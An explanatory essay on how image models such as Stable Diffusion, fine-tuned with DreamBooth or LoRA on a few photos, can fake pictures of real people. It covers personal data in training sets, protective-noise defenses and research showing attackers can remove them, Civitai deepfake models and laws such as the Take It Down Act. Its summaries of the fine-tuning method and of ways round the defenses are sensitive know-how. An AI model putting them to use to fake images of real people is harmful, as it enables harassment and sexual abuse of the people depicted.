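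Fortune (2023) noted that the Stanford team had scanned only LAION's data, so other public datasets could contain similar material. Hong and colleagues did not look for abuse images in CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion entries that overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, but they found plenty of personal information there. They used software to search a random thousandth of the dataset, then checked the flagged pictures by hand. They found 805 résumés and cover letters that did not look fake, and matched 168 of them to people with an online presence, counting a match only if at least three details agreed. From this they estimated that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents.

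The team also found credit cards, passports and driver's licenses, as well as a photo of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition. Pictures like this often came from news articles or blogs, and the parents may have agreed to that use. To protect people, CommonPool's creators supplied software that blurs faces by default. The team estimated that it missed at least 100 million faces, and anyone who downloads the dataset can turn the blurring off.

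## Fake photos of an invented man

A stranger would have been unlikely to get Lapine's face out of Stable Diffusion, but a user with a few photos of someone can train the model to generate that person's face. On December 9, 2022, Ars Technica published a demonstration by Edwards of the possible consequences, using an invented man.

According to a Daily Kos essay published on January 1, 2023, Edwards's team used an AI-generated man called John as their test subject. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures of him with DreamBooth, then generated new scenes of him dressed as a clown in a bar, half-naked by a playground, and naked in his empty classroom. Edwards wrote that the model could also show John breaking into a house or using drugs. Other scenes would harm only a particular person, such as a picture of someone drinking in a bar after they had pledged to stay sober.

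The team used an invented man because a real volunteer was reluctant to let them publish altered pictures. The volunteer's reluctance illustrates the risk of fake photos almost as well as the pictures do.

Edwards claimed that as few as five photos were enough, and that anyone could take them from a social media account or a video. Edwards thought women were at special risk because the training data contained so many sexualized pictures of them. A model would often sexualize women even when the prompt didn't call for it, and people could easily use one to put a particular woman into pornography. The article discussed three remedies: watermarks required by law, deleting one's photos from the internet, and time, since the public might learn to trust a photo only if they trusted whoever shared it.

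### How DreamBooth learns a subject

A team at Google Research and Boston University developed DreamBooth to put a pet or a favorite object into new scenes. An image model can generate dogs in general, but even a very detailed prompt will not produce one particular dog. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) solved this by giving the model a new word for the subject.

The DreamBooth paper captions every photo of a particular dog "a [V] dog," where [V] stands for a rare string of characters. An ordinary word such as "special" works less well because the model has to separate the word from its existing meaning. The class word, "dog," lets the model draw on its general knowledge of dogs. After seeing four photos of a cat from the front, the model could draw the same cat from behind.

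The class word strongly affected how closely generated pictures resembled the real subject. The team scored resemblance on a scale where different real photos of the same subject averaged 0.774. Generated pictures scored 0.744 with the correct class word, 0.454 with a wrong one, and 0.303 with none. A backpack labeled "can" sometimes came out cylindrical.

Training on so few pictures can also damage the model's general knowledge, until every dog it draws looks like the new one. To prevent this, the team had the original model generate some ordinary dogs and included them in the training. In slightly simplified notation, the training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

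*L* = E[ *w*ₜ‖*f*(*α*ₜ*x* + *σ*ₜ*ε*, *c*) − *x*‖² + *λw*ₛ‖*f*(*α*ₛ*y* + *σ*ₛ*ε*′, *d*) − *y*‖² ]

Here *x* is a photo of the subject and *ε* is random noise. The software mixes them in amounts set by *α*ₜ and *σ*ₜ at noise level *t*. The model *f* uses the mixture and the encoded caption *c* ("a [V] dog") to estimate the clean photo. The double bars measure how far the estimate is from *x*, and *w*ₜ sets how much an error at that noise level counts.

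After the plus sign, the formula does the same with *y*, one of the ordinary dog pictures, and its caption *d* ("a dog"), using new noise *ε*′ and another noise level *s*. The number *λ* sets how much the ordinary dogs count compared with the subject. E means the average over all the pictures, noise and noise levels.

In a test on 15 subjects, using the ordinary pictures made other members of the class look less like the subject, reducing their similarity score from 0.664 to 0.493. The likeness of the subject itself became slightly worse, falling from 0.712 to 0.684.

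Ruiz and colleagues recommended three to five photos, but they tested 21 objects and nine animals, and no people. The number needed also depended on the subject. Two photos, and sometimes one, were enough for a corgi, while an unusual backpack needed at least three. Their paper therefore only indirectly supports the claim that five photos are enough for a human face. They discuss misuse in one paragraph of the appendix, where they acknowledge that "malicious parties might try to use such images to mislead viewers" and call this a common issue with such tools.

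### How convincing the fakes were

The John demonstration had a single subject, and his source photos were AI-generated. An image model may learn such a face more easily than a real one because the face already resembles those the model produces. Daily Kos called the results virtually indistinguishable from real photos but described no test of whether viewers could tell the difference.

Other people tried the method on themselves that autumn. In *The Frightening Essence of our AI-Distilled Selves*, the writer and printer Peter Rukavina described training a model on 18 photos and generating about a hundred pictures. Almost all of them looked like him, though often older than he would have liked. A reader who tried it complained of looking like a criminal in most of the results. These trials support the claim about likeness better than the example of John does, because they used real people's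 faces. But a good likeness is not always a believable photo, and Rukavina's pictures included a cartoon and a magazine cover.

The filmmaker Kyle Vorbach faked a month of his life with AI-generated photos. Schneider (2022), in *Man Fakes an Entire Month of His Life Using AI Generated Photos*, reported that Vorbach had posted pictures of a Halloween costume he never wore and a trip to New York he never took, where he met an AI-generated friend. He later faked a nice apartment and a better career in Los Angeles. Vorbach said he had "successfully tricked everyone I know."

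That is some evidence that people believed the pictures, although it rests on his own word. His friends had no reason to doubt a vacation photo, and they might have looked harder at a picture of him burgling a house. The project also took a lot of work. Vorbach sifted through thousands of images "all day and all night," and Schneider concluded that faking the life took as much time as living it.

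Edwards's warning was therefore sound in December 2022, but it made the threat look easier to carry out than it was. Five photos of a person were probably enough to produce a likeness in many cases. Making a convincing fake also took patience and a willingness to discard most of the results, though a vindictive former partner might well have both.

### Taking photos offline

Deleting photos is the only one of the three remedies that people can carry out themselves, but it was never very good advice. If five pictures are enough, someone who deletes 95 out of 100 gains almost nothing. Friends, schools and employers post pictures as well, and saved copies remain. Daily Kos pointed out that politicians and celebrities could not follow the advice.

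The advice to delete online photos has become less useful as the tools have improved. *DreamTuner: Single Image is Enough for Subject-Driven Generation* (December 2023) described a method that needs one reference picture, though it found that a little fine-tuning improved the likeness. A single staff photo on an employer's website could now be enough. Deleting photos may still help someone who has hardly any online, but most people would give up a lot for little protection.

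### Protective noise

Some researchers have tried to make photos useless for training so that people can keep them online. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, proposed adding faint noise to each photo before posting it. People should barely notice the noise, but a model trained on the photo should learn a distorted face.

To find the right noise, the software trains a stand-in for the model an attacker might build. It then looks for the change *δ* to a photo *x* that does the most damage:

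*δ* = arg max *L*(*x* + *δ*), where |*δ*| ≤ *η*

*L* is the stand-in's error in reconstructing the altered photo, and "arg max" means the value of *δ* that makes this error as large as possible. The limit *η* keeps the change to each pixel small. The software finds *δ* through many small adjustments. In the version that worked best, the software also keeps training the stand-in on the altered photos so that it stays close to what an attacker would end up with.

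The team tested this on 50 people from a public collection of face photos, using four photos of each. Software failed to find a face in 7 percent of the pictures generated from unprotected photos and 63 percent of those generated from protected ones. Forty volunteers also judged sets of six generated pictures. On average, they rated 4.72 of the six as good quality without protection and 0.42 with it. The average number they thought looked like the right person fell from 3.70 to 1.16. On a second collection of faces, protection raised the failure rate only from 10 to 31 percent.

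These tests assumed that the attacker had only protected photos. The team also tried mixing in clean ones:

| Protected photos out of four | Generated pictures with no detectable face | Similarity to the real person |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 7% | 0.63 |

The protection did almost nothing when three clean photos were available. This is a serious problem for anyone who posted pictures before 2023 or whose friends post pictures of them. Le and colleagues suggested that every social network could add the noise, with lawmakers' support.

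Compressing the protected photos as JPEG files also weakened the defense. The share of generated pictures without a detectable face fell from 63 percent to between 8 and 19 percent, depending on the setting. Le and colleagues wrote that this "slightly weakens" the defense, because the pictures still scored badly on a general measure of image quality. That understates the damage, since the faces were much easier to recognize again. Social networks routinely compress uploads, so a photo could lose much of its protection before an attacker saw it.

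Later researchers were less optimistic. Onikubo and Matsui (2024), in *High-Frequency Anti-DreamBooth*, found that an attacker could remove the protective noise. They proposed adding stronger noise along the edges within a picture, where it is harder to remove, but acknowledged that people might see it up close and that attempts to remove it still weakened it. Ye, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, compared eight kinds of protective noise. None was best overall, and the results varied greatly from person to person, so users can't know how well the noise will protect their own face.

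*Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four defenses, including Onikubo and Matsui's, against attackers who first clean up the photos. None of the four remained effective, and Chen and colleagues warned of "a false sense of security." They also found that the noise often left visible stripes or patterns, from which an attacker would know there was noise to remove.

The protective noise in a posted photo is fixed, while an attacker can wait for better tools. Some newer tools copy a face without fine-tuning, so there is no training for the noise to disrupt. *DLADiff* (2025) describes a defense meant to work against both these tools and fine-tuning. Protective noise might stop a careless attacker, but it isn't reliable enough to make posting a photo safe.

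### What people did with the tools

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, opened in November 2022, a month before the John demonstration. Using the site's "Celebrity" tag, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of Oxford counted 34,439 models meant to produce a particular real person, with almost 15 million downloads in total (*Deepfakes on Demand*, 2025). In December 2024 alone, users uploaded nearly 2,400 more.

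Four-fifths of these models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. Some of their makers said they had used as few as 20 pictures, which is more than Edwards's five but far fewer than many people have on Instagram. A small group uploaded many of the models. One user had uploaded 975, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

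The study strongly supports what Edwards wrote about women. The team labeled 2,083 deepfake models by hand on Civitai and the larger site Hugging Face, and 96 percent of them depicted women, as did 97 of the 100 most popular "Celebrity" models. Many had tags or descriptions that hinted at sexual use. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban the models that could make them, so an uploader could stay within the rules by choosing modest sample images.

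The evidence about private people is weaker, because a search for "Celebrity" mostly finds celebrities. But more than a thousand of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers. Downloads don't show how many pictures people made, or of what kind, and the team generated none for ethical reasons. The count also leaves out models that people trained at home and kept private, which is probably what someone targeting a classmate or colleague would do. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 percent of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Several students may have heard of the same case, but the survey is better evidence than the Civitai figures that the problem affects ordinary people.

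More recent fakes have become harder to spot. 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* described pictures that had spread on X over several months. Some are real red-carpet photos of actors, edited to make the dress a little more revealing or change the pose. Others are fully generated gym selfies. The reporter, who regularly covers AI images, doubted they would recognize these fakes while scrolling. The accounts that post them get millions of views, and X pays users for engagement.

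These pictures resemble the milder scenes of John, which were believable because they showed nothing very surprising. Some carried the visible watermark of Grok, the AI system on X, and spread anyway. Hany Farid, an expert on image forensics, told 404 Media that "the volume and the sophistication of the fakes is nothing we've seen before." The targets were famous, but the same edit works on anyone and needs only one photo of them.

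### The law on intimate deepfakes

When Edwards's article came out, the United States had no federal law against publishing intimate deepfakes of adults. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires platforms to remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request.

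James Strahler of Ohio was probably the first person convicted under the law, according to the Justice Department. He had harassed former partners and others, and had more than 100 AI models on his phone. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reported that he had made more than 700 images for a website devoted to child sexual abuse material. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported that a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The case is close to what Edwards had feared for private people. The sentence is weak evidence of how courts will treat a deepfake on its own, because Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child abuse. Experts told Michigan Public that such cases were becoming harder to prosecute.

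The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the removal rule on May 19, 2026. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints and wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. It then warned 12 "nudify" services, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes, that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC accused them of offering no way to request removal, not of offering the tool. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, tells people whose requests have gone unanswered to report the platform after 48 hours.

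The removal rule is useful, but it applies only after someone has published the picture and the victim has found it. It covers identical copies, while a model can generate any number of slightly different ones. Security Management's *Researchers* reports that by May 2025, sharing a sexually explicit deepfake was an offense in England and Wales, and the British government wanted to act earlier by making it an offense to create one too.

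Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology itself. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, sued in July 2026 to block the ban. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) had no sympathy for such apps or for Musk, but thought the law was so broad that it was clearly unconstitutional.

Most of what Edwards's team imagined for John falls outside the Take It Down Act, because a picture of a man breaking into a house or drinking in a bar is not intimate. Many of the altered photos on X may also fall outside it, since the women in them are still dressed. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would let people report AI deepfakes for removal, although some senators had raised free speech concerns, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. Under the current act, a real teacher in John's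 position could have the nude pictures removed but might have to sue for defamation over a fake mugshot.
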